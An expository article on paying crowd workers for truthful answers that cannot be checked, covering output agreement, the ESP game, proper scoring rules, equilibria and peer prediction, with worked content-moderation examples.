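# Paying crowd workers for truthful answers without checking them: output agreement, peer prediction and related payment rules

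## The problem: paying for answers that nobody can check

Crowdsourcing means splitting a large job into small tasks and paying many people, usually over the internet, to do them. A website may buy thousands of judgements on whether images break its rules. A social scientist may buy survey answers, and a company that trains language models may buy opinions on which of two replies is better. The buyer is called the requester, and the people who answer are called workers. Marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific connect them.

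Requesters often cannot check the answers they pay for. Since 2004, economists and computer scientists have proposed payment rules that instead compare each worker's answer with those of other workers who saw the same item. The simplest rule, output agreement, pays workers when their answers match. Most of the others are meant to fix its faults, and they differ mainly in how much the requester has to know in advance and how much the workers have to do. Researchers call the general problem "information elicitation without verification". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 rules for it.

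Sometimes an answer can't be checked because no correct answer exists. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) give a product's "quality" as an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the paper that introduced peer prediction. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) give another in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, where two people who compare the same pair of texts may simply prefer different ones. In other cases a correct answer exists but only the worker knows it, such as how often a product has broken down or which side effects a patient in a drug trial has felt. Checking can also cost too much to be practical, as it does on citizen-science websites where volunteers classify galaxies, an example from Zhang and Chen (2014) in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*. Finally, the outcome may become public but be under the rater's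 control. Miller and colleagues note that a member of an admissions committee who can veto a candidate will always turn out to have been "right" about a rejection.

When workers judge whether images break a website's rules, the obstacle to checking their answers is cost. A panel of experts could settle most images, but a requester who hired the panel for every image would not need the crowd.

Lehmann advises requesters to use the truth where it is available. A worker whose pay depends on the truth does best by being accurate, whatever other workers do, but if pay depends on other workers' answers, the best answer to give depends on what they report. Lehmann also notes that the truth doesn't have to be revealed for every answer. Accuracy remains the best policy as long as there is a real chance of a check, although if the requester checks one answer in a hundred, the payment on that answer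 has to be a hundred times larger to give the same incentive.

### What fixed pay and test questions can do

The most common contract pays the same amount for any answer. Lehmann objects that if looking properly at an item takes any time or effort, a worker who cares only about money will not do it, because the pay is the same either way. Paying by the task makes this worse, because a worker who rushes earns more per hour, as Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but companies that supply workers by the hour may set quotas that bring it back. Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe early studies in which higher pay did not improve quality, and later ones in which it did, on tasks where more time or care could improve the result.

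Many people do careful work for fixed pay anyway, out of interest or conscience, so careless work is a risk and not a certainty. The risk has grown because language models make it very easy to produce a plausible answer without thinking. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey on privacy with 250 people in the summer of 2025 and paid everyone a flat fee, including those they suspected of using a language model. The share of respondents who seemed to have used one ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin inferred use from traces such as copying and pasting and could not confirm it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers and found that 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds had noticed machine-written answers.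 They conclude that reliable detection is not yet feasible. Both papers deal mainly with written answers, and a one-click label leaves even less to inspect.

The standard remedy is to mix in test questions, or gold questions, which look like the rest but whose answers the requester already knows. The requester can then measure each worker's accuracy and pay, warn or exclude them based on it. This works. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried five ways of improving a job in which workers drew boxes around faces in photographs, including bonuses and higher pay for crowded pictures. Only test questions that told workers how they were doing improved the boxes, and the best version raised accuracy by about 7% compared with having no such tests.

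According to Liu and colleagues, test questions must resemble ordinary items and have answers that are certain. To find such questions, they used a model trained to predict human preferences and kept the pairs of texts on which it was most confident. In an experiment with 90 workers on Prolific, they compared these questions with a cruder test, an item that tells the worker which option to select. The realistic questions separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones more sharply.

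Making test questions costs money, and Hettiachchi and colleagues observe that requesters turn to crowds mostly where correct answers are scarce. Workers also come to recognise questions that are reused. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can pool what they know to identify a small set of test questions in a large batch. They then answer only those questions carefully.

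Liu and colleagues identify a subtler weakness in paying a bonus to workers whose estimated level of care on *n* test questions clears a bar. If a worker's care were fixed, adding questions would very quickly make the result almost certain. But workers choose how careful to be, and the more accurate the test, the closer to the bar they can safely let their care fall, so some luck remains in the outcome. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), much more slowly than if care were fixed.

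However many test questions the requester has, they also cannot make a worker's pay depend on giving an honest opinion about ambiguous items, where the requester most wants one. Test questions cover items with clear answers, so a worker who finds an item ambiguous can guess that it is probably not a test.

### Looking at the item and saying what one saw

A worker's *signal* is what they privately observe or believe about an item, for example that an image breaks the rules. Their *report* is the answer they submit, which may differ from their signal. A *peer* is another worker, usually picked at random, whose report the requester uses to set the first worker's pay.

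A report can go wrong in two ways. The worker may never have looked, so the report has no real signal behind it, or may have looked and then reported something else. Miller and colleagues treat the first as a problem of effort and the second as a problem of honesty. They say raters shade the truth to be nice, to avoid retaliation, or to make others think well of them. An anonymous worker labelling images has few such motives, and is tempted to misreport mostly when the payment rule pays more for some other answer.

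A rule may make honesty the best choice for workers who have looked at an item, yet pay so little extra for looking that nobody bothers. Zhang and Chen leave effort out and assume that workers already have their signals. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) models effort as the probability that a worker looks at each item. A worker who doesn't look guesses at random, giving each answer as often as it usually occurs, regardless of the item.

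### The running example

To compare payment rules, we need to know what a worker believes about a peer. Suppose that 20% of the items on a website break its rules. If an item breaks the rules, a worker who looks at it sees "problem" with probability 0.6 and "fine" otherwise. If it doesn't, the worker sees "problem" with probability 0.1 and "fine" otherwise.

All workers know these figures before they see any item. This shared belief about how often each signal occurs and how workers' signals are related is the *common prior*. The workers are also *symmetric*, meaning that the same probabilities apply to each of them and that, given whether the item breaks the rules, one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Both assumptions are demanding, because real workers differ in skill and may start from different beliefs. But Zhang and Chen note that several of the best-known rules,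 including the original peer prediction method, assume this symmetry.

The chance that two workers both see "problem" comes from adding the two kinds of item together:

- both see "problem": 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.072 + 0.008 = 0.08
- both see "fine": 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.032 + 0.648 = 0.68
- the first sees "problem" and the second "fine": 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.048 + 0.072 = 0.12

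The opposite mixed pair also has probability 0.12, and the four cases add up to 1.

| | Peer sees "problem" | Peer sees "fine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker sees "problem"** | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| **Worker sees "fine"** | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Each worker sees "problem" 20% of the time. The share of items that break the rules is also 20%, but this is a coincidence, because 40% of the "problem" signals are false alarms.

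If the two workers' signals were independent, both would see "problem" on only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items, but both see it on 8%. If one worker guessed without looking, still saying "problem" for one item in five, both would say "problem" on only 4% of items. Without an answer key, this extra agreement is the requester's only evidence that workers are looking at the items.

A worker who has seen an item uses the signal to revise the prior, which is called *Bayesian updating*. Out of 1,000 items, a given worker would see a "problem" in 120 of the 200 that break the rules and in 80 of the 800 that do not. A worker who sees "problem" therefore believes that the item breaks the rules with probability 120/200 = 0.6, up from 0.2. The chance that a peer also sees "problem" is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which can be read more directly from the table as 0.08/0.20. For a worker who saw "fine",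 the chance that the peer saw "problem" is 0.12/0.80 = 0.15.

| The worker saw | Belief that the peer saw "problem" | Belief that the peer saw "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| "problem" | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "fine" | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The two rows differ, and every rule that compares reports depends on that difference. Zhang and Chen prove that if two signals leave a worker with identical beliefs about everyone else's signals, no payment rule without an answer key can give the worker a strict incentive to report the one they actually received.

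### Proper scoring rules

Several of the rules use beliefs like the 0.40 and 0.15 in this table, and they do it with scoring rules, a tool borrowed from weather forecasting. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probabilities they announced and what then happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as *proper* if announcing one's true belief gives the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement gives a lower one.

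The best-known example is the quadratic rule. If the forecaster gives probability *q*ₖ to each possible outcome *k*, and outcome *j* happens, the score is

2*q*ⱼ − Σₖ *q*ₖ²

The first term increases with the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The second reduces the payment more as the forecast becomes more concentrated on a few outcomes, which stops people from exaggerating.

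Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a probability of 0.7. If she announces 0.7, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so she scores 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. If she announces that rain is certain, she scores 1 if it rains and −1 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.4. In general, with two outcomes, announcing *q* when she believes *p* lowers her expected score by 2(*p* − *q*)², so a small lie lowers it only slightly and a large one much more.

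A payment rule that seems reasonable can reward exaggeration. Suppose the forecaster earned the probability she had placed on what happened. If she believed an event had a 0.7 chance, reporting that honestly would earn her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while claiming the event was certain would earn 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery describe this "linear" score as intuitively appealing but not proper.

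A proper rule stays proper if you multiply all its scores by a positive number or add a constant to them. A requester can therefore scale the payments until looking is worth the effort, and add enough to keep them from going negative. This assumes that people care about their average pay and not about the risk. *Double or Nothing* (2014), which proposes a payment rule for test questions, defends this assumption by arguing that workers do tens or hundreds of tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon average out.

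### Truthful and uninformative equilibria

A forecast of rain can be scored against a public fact that the forecaster cannot influence. A requester with no answer key can score a worker only against other workers' reports, and those workers choose their reports with their own pay in mind. Whether a worker earns more by being honest therefore depends on what the others do.

An *equilibrium* is a situation in which no worker can raise their expected pay by changing their own behaviour while the others carry on as before. In a *truthful equilibrium*, everyone reports their signal. This is a weaker guarantee than that of a proper scoring rule, under which honesty is a forecaster's best choice whatever anyone else does. It is also of little use if other choices pay as well as honesty. Under fixed pay, as Miller and colleagues observe, any behaviour is an equilibrium, including honesty, because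 nothing a worker does changes the pay. They therefore look for a strict equilibrium, in which a worker who departs from the truth expects to earn less.

In an *uninformative equilibrium*, workers' reports do not depend on their signals. For example, every worker might click "fine" on every item without opening it. If a worker's peer is certain to say "fine", the peer's report contains no information about the item, and the worker may gain nothing by looking at it. The same payment rule can have both a truthful equilibrium and an uninformative one, and proving that the truthful one exists does not show which one real workers will reach.

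### Two conditions on signals

Whether a rule has a truthful equilibrium often depends on how strongly a worker's signal predicts that a peer has the same signal. Two versions of this requirement are common.

Signals are *self-dominating* if a worker who sees a signal thinks the peer is more likely to have seen that signal than any other. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) consider this reasonable when everyone observes the same thing, such as the number of customers in a restaurant at one moment. They note that it can fail when a customer is unhappy with a product that has an excellent reputation, because the customer may conclude that they got a bad sample and still believe that most buyers are satisfied.

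Signals are *self-predicting* if, for every signal, workers who have it assign a higher probability to a peer having it than workers with any other signal do. Workers need not think that most people share their signal.

In the second table above, self-dominance compares the numbers along a row, and self-prediction compares them down a column. A worker who saw "fine" assigns probability 0.85 to the peer having seen "fine" and 0.15 to "problem", so that row passes. A worker who saw "problem" assigns only 0.40 to the peer having seen "problem" and 0.60 to "fine", so the example is not self-dominating. It is self-predicting, because the worker who saw "problem" assigns a higher probability to "problem" than the other worker does (0.40 against 0.15), and the worker who saw "fine" assigns a higher probability to "fine" (0.85 against 0.60).

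Faltings and colleagues define self-prediction slightly differently. In their version, when a worker sees a signal, the probability that a peer saw the same signal must rise by a larger proportion than that of any other signal. Seeing "problem" doubles the chance that a peer saw "problem", from 0.2 to 0.4, and cuts the chance that a peer saw "fine" from 0.8 to 0.6. With symmetric workers the two definitions are equivalent, because both compare how often a pair of signals occurs with how often it would occur by chance. With only two signals, self-prediction holds if seeing a signal makes it more likely that a peer saw the same one. It is then the weaker of the two conditions, though Faltings and colleagues caution that this ordering may not hold when there are more signals.

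Self-dominance also fails in examples that were not built to show it failing. Miller and colleagues use a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and that gives a good experience with probability 0.85 if it is good and 0.45 if it is bad. A buyer who has a bad experience still puts the chance that the next buyer has a good one at 0.54. In the moderation example, self-dominance fails because violations are rare. If half of the items broke the rules, equally accurate workers who saw "problem" would expect a peer to agree with probability 0.185/0.35, or about 0.53, and the signals would be self-dominating. With these workers, the condition holds when violations make up between 40% and 90% of the items, and few websites have that many.

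## Output agreement: paying workers when their answers match

Output agreement asks two people the same question and pays both if they give the same answer. It is easy to explain to workers, and the requester doesn't need data on what workers believe. Its weakness is that it pays workers for guessing what a peer will say, which may differ from what they saw themselves.

### The ESP game

In 2003, no computer program could reliably tell what an arbitrary picture showed, so search engines relied on the text around it. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) described an online game that got people to describe pictures for fun. Von Ahn and Dabbish called it the ESP game because players have to "think like each other".

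The game's server pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same image. Each types words without seeing the other's, and they cannot communicate. As soon as both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next image. A round lasts two and a half minutes, and a pair that agrees on 15 images gets a large bonus. The instructions never ask players to describe the image, but it is the only thing the two have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something about it.

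Players tend to agree first on very general words, such as "man" or "picture". The game therefore makes each agreed word a *taboo word*, which later pairs cannot type for that image. If "purse", "bag", "brown" and "handbag" are all taboo, the next pair has to find something more specific. When pairs keep passing on an image, the game retires it.

Von Ahn and Dabbish noted that players could cheat if a popular website told everyone to type "a" for every image. Players who followed the advice would match each other every time, and the labels would be worthless. Random pairing makes this harder, because players do not know who their partner is. The server also starts games only every 30 seconds, so two friends who log in together are unlikely to be paired. A sudden fall in the time pairs need to agree would reveal large-scale cheating, and the server could then pair players with recordings of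 earlier games, whose answers are already fixed.

Over four months in 2003, 13,630 players produced about 1.27 million labels for some 294,000 images. Fifteen people who had not played then judged the first six labels of each of 20 images. On average, they would have used 85% of the words to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and thought that under 2% had nothing to do with the image. That is a very good result for a rule that doesn't require players to describe the image. But the players played for fun, and a worker who wants to finish quickly and be paid has more reason to look for a shortcut.

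The labels were accurate, but many of them gave the requester little information. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game encourages "obvious" labels because those are the most likely to match. A language model can often predict such labels from the words already attached to an image.

Exact matching suits single words and multiple-choice questions. For numbers or longer texts, the requester can pay more the closer two reports are. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) defines the general rule, in which the requester chooses a measure of the distance *d* between two reports and a payment *h*(*d*) that falls as the distance grows. If two people transcribe the same recording, for instance, the distance could be the number of character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other, and each person could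 earn a fixed sum minus that number.

### When matching rewards the truth

If a multiple-choice question pays 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, a worker's expected pay for an answer is the probability that the peer gives the same answer. If the peer is honest, this is the probability that the peer saw the corresponding signal. So honesty is a worker's best reply to honest peers if signals are self-dominating. Faltings and colleagues point out that the requester doesn't need to know any of these probabilities. Workers can start from different beliefs, as long as signals are self-dominating under each worker's beliefs.

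The moderation example doesn't meet this condition. With honest peers, a worker who saw "problem" earns 0.4 on average by telling the truth and 0.6 by saying "fine". A worker who saw "fine" does best by telling the truth, which earns 0.85 on average. A worker with honest peers therefore earns the most by always saying "fine", which doesn't require looking at the images.

The table gives a worker's average pay per item, before they know what they will see.

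| What the worker does | If peers are honest | If peers always say "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports the signal | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Always says "fine" | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Guesses, saying "problem" one time in five | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Saying "fine" pays best in both columns. If everyone says it, everyone earns the maximum, and the requester pays full price for reports that contain no information. Raising the pay for a match doesn't help, because it multiplies every number in the table by the same factor, so "fine" still pays best.

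With the same workers on a website where half of the items break the rules, honesty would be an equilibrium, though a fragile one. Honest workers would match 67% of the time, and a worker who always said "fine" while the others were honest would match 65% of the time. Looking at the image would add only 0.02 to a worker's average pay, which may not be worth the effort. If all workers always said "fine", their answers would always match and they would all earn 1.

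The condition can also fail when it seems to hold. Workers rarely see just "problem" or "fine". Images range from harmless to appalling, and each worker has to decide which ones count as a problem. In an example from *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025), each worker's impression of an item is a number, the sum of a quality that all workers perceive alike and the worker's own error. The quality and the error each follow the standard bell curve, centred on 0. The requester asks workers to report "high" if their impression is above a threshold and "low" otherwise.

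Suppose the line is at 0.1. Workers above it think a peer is above it too with probability 0.64, and workers below it think a peer is below it with probability 0.69. If workers knew only which side of the line their impressions fell on, output agreement would be truthful. But a worker whose impression is 0.11 knows that exact value, suspects that some of it is error, and puts the chance that a peer is above the line at only 0.48, so saying "low" pays better.

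Once workers just above 0.1 say "low", the line has in effect moved up, perhaps to 0.13. Workers just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch. In the model of Frongillo and colleagues, the line keeps rising until everyone says "low" about everything. A line below 0 falls until everyone says "high". Only a line at exactly 0 holds, and the smallest error starts it moving. More generally, they prove that a line can hold only where a worker exactly on it thinks a peer is equally likely to fall on either side. This prediction is theoretical and assumes that workers notice small differences in expected pay, but it means that the requester cannot choose how strict the standard should be.

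Two later kinds of rule fix the basic fault. One pays more for a match on a rare answer, and the other randomly changes some reports of a worker who gives one answer too often.

### What players know in common

Output agreement has poor incentives in theory, yet the ESP game used it to collect many useful labels. To explain this, Waggoner and Chen (2013) argue in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that matching gets people to report what they know in common, which is less than what each of them knows but often still useful.

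The model starts with a list of possible *states of the world*. For an image, a state is a full description, for example that the image shows a bird, that the bird is a woodcock, and that there is grass behind it. All players share a prior over the states.

A player's knowledge is a *partition* of this list, meaning a division of the states into groups whose members the player cannot tell apart. Someone who can't tell one bird from another has all the bird pictures in one group, while someone who can recognize woodcocks has the woodcock pictures in a separate group. The player's signal is the group that contains the true state, which they learn when they see the image.

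Something is *common knowledge* if every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. The model represents common knowledge as a partition, the *meet* of the players' partitions. The meet is the finest division of the states in which every player can always tell which part contains the true state, and it is often surprisingly coarse.

Suppose there are three states, 1, 2 and 3. The first player can tell state 1 from the others but can't tell 2 from 3, and the second player can tell all three apart. The meet then has two groups, one containing state 1 and the other containing states 2 and 3. Both players always know whether the state is 1, and each knows that the other knows.

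Suppose instead the second player recognises state 3 but confuses 1 and 2. The meet is then a single group containing all three states, so the players have no common knowledge about which one is true. For example, if the state is 3, both players know it isn't 1. But the first player thinks it might be 2, and in state 2 the second player would think it might be 1. So the first player can't be sure that the second has ruled out state 1.

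A player can also base an answer on only part of what they know. In Waggoner and Chen's example, someone who knows that today is August 2nd might say "it is August" or, less specifically, "it is summer". To count as answering at the level of seasons, they would have to say "summer" on every summer day and could never say "spring" in August. Honest reporting in the usual sense is the most specific kind of answer, and answering from the prior, whatever one has seen, is the least specific. Answering from common knowledge lies between the two.

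The main theorem is that output agreement has a strict equilibrium in which both players answer from common knowledge, provided that pay falls strictly as the distance between reports grows. The theorem holds for any partitions and any question that has one correct answer for each set of beliefs. In this equilibrium, both players use the same information, so they give the same answer and earn the maximum. A player who gives any other answer earns less.

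A player who recognises a woodcock types "bird" if the partner may not know what a woodcock is. Lehmann calls output agreement games guessing games in disguise. The requester can influence the result by choosing the players. If everyone in the group knows birds, "woodcock" is common knowledge too. Von Ahn and Dabbish had already proposed something similar, which they called "theme rooms". Ordinary players would label a photograph of a professor "man" or "woman", whereas students at the professor's university might type the professor's name.

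The theorem applies better to the ESP game than to content moderation. Most people can see that a picture contains a car, and they know that others can see it too. In the moderation example, a worker can never rule out that the peer saw the opposite, so the workers' only common knowledge about an item is the prior. Under that prior, 80% of items are fine, so in the equilibrium that the theorem guarantees, everyone always says "fine".

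### Two limits on any rule without an answer key

Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule can elicit more than common knowledge from every group of workers. In their proof, one expert is grouped with workers who know nothing beyond the prior. These workers get the same signal in every state, so their reports cannot vary with the state. The expert's expected pay for each answer therefore doesn't depend on what the expert has seen. An answer that maximizes expected pay in one state does so in every state, so the expert has no strict incentive to change it when the truth changes.

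The argument is closely related to Zhang and Chen's result that no rule can distinguish two signals that leave a worker with the same beliefs about everyone else. It is also why expert knowledge is hard to buy without an answer key. If nobody else's report contains any information about what the expert knows, the requester has nothing to compare the expert's report with.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible group, but honesty is still possible in particular groups, such as the workers on the website where half of the items break the rules. A payment rule can do better than output agreement if its designer assumes something about what workers know, and every truthful rule relies on such an assumption. For example, the original peer prediction method assumes that different signals lead to different beliefs about peers, and that the requester knows these beliefs.

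Waggoner and Chen also show that every payment rule for multiple-choice questions has an uninformative equilibrium, in which players' answers don't depend on their signals. The proof starts with a simpler game in which players have no signals and just choose answers and collect the payments. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium (possibly one in which players choose at random), so this simpler game has one. If the players use the same choices in the original game whatever they see, nobody gains by deviating, because a player's signal doesn't help predict the others' answers.

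The requester can still try to keep workers out of the bad equilibrium. Random pairing helps because the image is then the only thing two strangers can coordinate on. The requester can also check a few answers or add a trusted player who always plays the good equilibrium. In the many-player version of output agreement that Waggoner and Chen describe, a single trusted player could take part in one game in every thousand, chosen at random. But output agreement pays workers the maximum in the bad equilibrium, so those who find it have no reason to leave.

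### Reasoning about the other player's answer

Even if a good equilibrium exists, players have to find it. The ESP game gives them no obvious starting point except their own honest answer, and answering honestly may not be an equilibrium. A player might start there, work out the best reply to an honest partner, realise that the partner is doing the same, work out the best reply to that, and so on. Waggoner and Chen ask where such reasoning would lead, without claiming that people reason this way.

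For questions about an average, output agreement leads players to the answer implied by their common knowledge. The requester pays each player a fixed sum minus the squared distance between the two reports. A player's best reply is then the average report they expect from their partner. If the players share a prior, repeatedly taking best replies always converges.

Suppose the moderation workers report the probability that an item breaks the rules, and the requester pays them in this way. A worker who saw "problem" believes the probability is 0.6, and a worker who saw "fine" believes it is 0.1. At each step, the worker who saw "problem" gives weight 0.4 to the report of a peer who saw "problem" and 0.6 to the report of a peer who saw "fine". The worker who saw "fine" gives these reports weights of 0.15 and 0.85.

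| Step | Report after seeing "problem" | Report after seeing "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest belief | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Best reply to honest peers | 0.300 | 0.175 |
| Best reply to that | 0.225 | 0.194 |
| One step further | 0.206 | 0.198 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The reports converge on 0.2, the share of all items that break the rules. This is the correct answer based on common knowledge alone, but the requester could have found it without asking anyone about the item. Each step of reasoning removes three quarters of the gap between the two reports, so the requester does best when workers reason only a few steps ahead.

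When the question asks for the most likely answer (the mode) or the median, the reasoning can end at the wrong answer. Waggoner and Chen prove this with an example that uses two abstract symbols, which can also be applied to content moderation. Suppose 40% of images break the rules, 35% look suspicious but are allowed, and 25% are plainly harmless. An expert can tell which images break the rules, but doesn't know which of the allowed ones look suspicious to other people. A novice recognises the plainly harmless images but can't tell the suspicious ones from the real violations. Each earns 1 if their answers match.

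An honest novice says "problem" about any image that looks suspicious, since 40/75, or 53%, of such images break the rules. When an expert sees an allowed image, it looks suspicious to the novice with probability 35/60, or 58%, so the expert expects the novice to say "problem" and does the same. The expert also says "problem" about real violations, and therefore about every image. The novice's best reply is then to say "problem" about every image too. This is an equilibrium, even though 60% of the images are fine. Both players report a problem even when an image is plainly harmless and both are certain that it is fine.

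Waggoner and Chen show that the example can be made arbitrarily extreme. The true answer can be "fine" almost always, with both players almost certain of it, and their reasoning can still lead both to say "problem" every time.

### If people expect others to agree with them

All of this assumes that workers apply probability theory correctly. Psychologists have long found that people overestimate how many others share their opinions, an error called the *false-consensus effect*. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2017), in *Inducing honest reporting of private information in the presence of social projection*, use this error to defend output agreement. They assume *social projection*, a strong form of the effect in which a person believes that their own answer to a multiple-choice question is the most popular one. Such a person expects to earn most by telling the truth.

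Social projection has the same effect as self-dominating signals, but it comes from workers' psychology rather than from how common each signal is. A worker who sees "problem" and assumes most people would see it too will report it, even on a website where violations are rare. If pay depends on the distance between answers, Carvalho and colleagues need the stronger assumption that people think their own answer is more likely than all the others combined. They also tested payment for agreement on Mechanical Turk and found some evidence that it made answers more accurate than offering no direct incentive for honesty.

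The defence is plausible for someone who answers a few questions and never learns the results, but weaker for a worker who labels thousands of images and sees the payments. If the peers are honest, that worker's "problem" reports will match only 40% of the time, so the worker may learn to say "fine".

### Matching a group instead of one person

A single peer's reports are noisy, but a requester can replace them with a summary of many people's reports. In 2017, Witkowski and colleagues proposed *proper proxy scoring*, which does this for probability forecasts. It uses a proper scoring rule, but replaces the actual outcome the rule requires with a combination of other people's forecasts.

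For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic rule can be written as 1 − 2(*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The proxy version replaces *y* with a value such as the average of the other forecasters' forecasts. A forecaster then earns the most by announcing what they expect that average to be.

Lehmann argues that this can encourage honesty if people think the combined forecast estimates the truth better than their own, but notes that Witkowski and colleagues do not claim it always does in theory. The moderation example shows that a better estimate is not enough to make honesty the best-paid choice. In a large honest crowd, the average forecast is about 0.40 for items that break the rules and 0.15 for items that don't. Its average squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.12 for one worker's honest forecast. But a worker who saw "problem" believes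 there is a 0.6 chance that the item breaks the rules, and so expects the average to be 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30. That worker earns the most by announcing 0.30 instead of 0.6.

The proxy has to be *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true probability on average. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that Witkowski and colleagues recommended the *extremized* average, which is an average moved closer to 0 or 1, because their data suggested that it was close to unbiased. In the moderation example, the right adjustment would turn 0.40 into 1 and 0.15 into 0. A worker who saw "problem" would then expect the proxy to be 0.6, and honesty would pay best. But the requester would have to know that honest averages settle at 0.40 and 0.15. A formula that moved every average below one half towards 0 would move 0.40 in the wrong direction.

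*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* also describes surrogate scoring rules. These rules build a yes-or-no guess at the truth from everyone's forecasts, estimate how often this guess is wrong in each direction, and correct the score so that on average it equals the score the real outcome would have given.

In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the requester randomly divides forecasters into groups and pays members more the closer their group's median forecast is to another group's. Lehmann describes it as output agreement between groups. He expects it to draw out more private information than matching individuals does, because a group's median is often more accurate than its members' own forecasts, and he thinks collusion is harder in groups. But he doubts that experts will share what only they know, since the other group's median is unlikely to reflect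 it. A member who persuades their group of something the other group has never heard of may move their own group's median closer to the truth but lower everyone's pay.

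## Peer prediction: paying for what an answer implies about a peer's answer

Output agreement penalises workers who see something unusual, and Miller and colleagues designed peer prediction to remove this penalty. The worker still submits only an answer. The requester uses the common prior to work out what someone whose signal matched that answer would expect a peer to say, treats this as the worker's forecast, and pays according to how well the forecast fits the peer's report.

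### Turning an answer into a forecast

In the moderation example, the requester treats a report of "problem" as a forecast that the peer will say "problem" with probability 0.40, and a report of "fine" as a forecast of 0.15. A rescaled version of the quadratic rule gives forecast *q* the score

1 − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the peer says "problem" and 0 if the peer says "fine". This leaves four possible payments.

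| | Peer says "problem" | Peer says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker says "problem"** (forecast 0.40) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| **Worker says "fine"** (forecast 0.15) | 0.28 | 0.98 |

In the first row, a worker who says "problem" earns more when the peer disagrees, because a forecast of 0.40 is closer to 0 than to 1. But workers can't choose what the peer says, so the relevant comparison is within each column. If the peer says "problem", a worker earns 0.36 more by saying "problem" than by saying "fine". If the peer says "fine", a worker earns 0.14 more by saying "fine". Because the first gain is larger, "problem" is the better report for anyone who thinks the probability that a peer will say it is above 0.275, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Under output agreement, the threshold is 0.5.

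With honest peers, the average payments are as follows.

| The worker saw | Reports it | Reports the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| "problem" | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| "fine" | 0.87 | 0.81 |

In both rows, an honest answer earns 0.0625 more on average, which is the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Before seeing the item, an honest worker expects to earn 0.85, while one who clicks "fine" without looking expects 0.84. The requester can widen this small difference by scaling up the payments.

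A short proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium for any number of possible answers and any strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose a worker sees signal *s* and the peer is honest. Let *g*(*s*) be the worker's belief about what the peer will report. If the worker answers *a*, the requester scores the forecast *g*(*a*). Because the rule is strictly proper, *g*(*s*) has a higher expected score than any other forecast. If different signals lead to different forecasts, only the answer *s* produces *g*(*s*), so every other answer has a lower expected payment. The same is true for every worker, so universal honesty is a strict equilibrium.

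The disappointed buyer in Miller and colleagues' example still thinks the next buyer will probably be satisfied. Under a logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, her expected score is −0.69 if she reports the bad experience and −0.75 if she hides it. She doesn't have to calculate these scores, but she has to trust that the requester has calculated them correctly. Few workers could check, and an honest worker who scores badly through bad luck may blame her honesty. Miller and colleagues suggest inviting outside experts to vouch for the system.

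### What the requester has to know

The proof depends on the requester making the same forecast as the worker, which requires them to share a prior. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past ratings. In their example, a website sorts products into nine types, according to whether 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of buyers like them, and uses its records to estimate how common each type is. A new product starts with a 50% chance of pleasing the next buyer. One good report raises the chance to 59%, and a bad report after that returns it to 50%.

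The worker's prior doesn't have to match the requester's exactly. Suppose a moderation worker agrees with the requester about how accurate workers are but not about what share of items break the rules. If peers are honest, the worker still does best by being honest as long as their estimate of that share is between about 8% and 55%. Below that range, even a worker who has seen a problem thinks the probability that a peer will say "problem" is under 0.275, and so says "fine". Above it, a worker who has seen nothing wrong says "problem".

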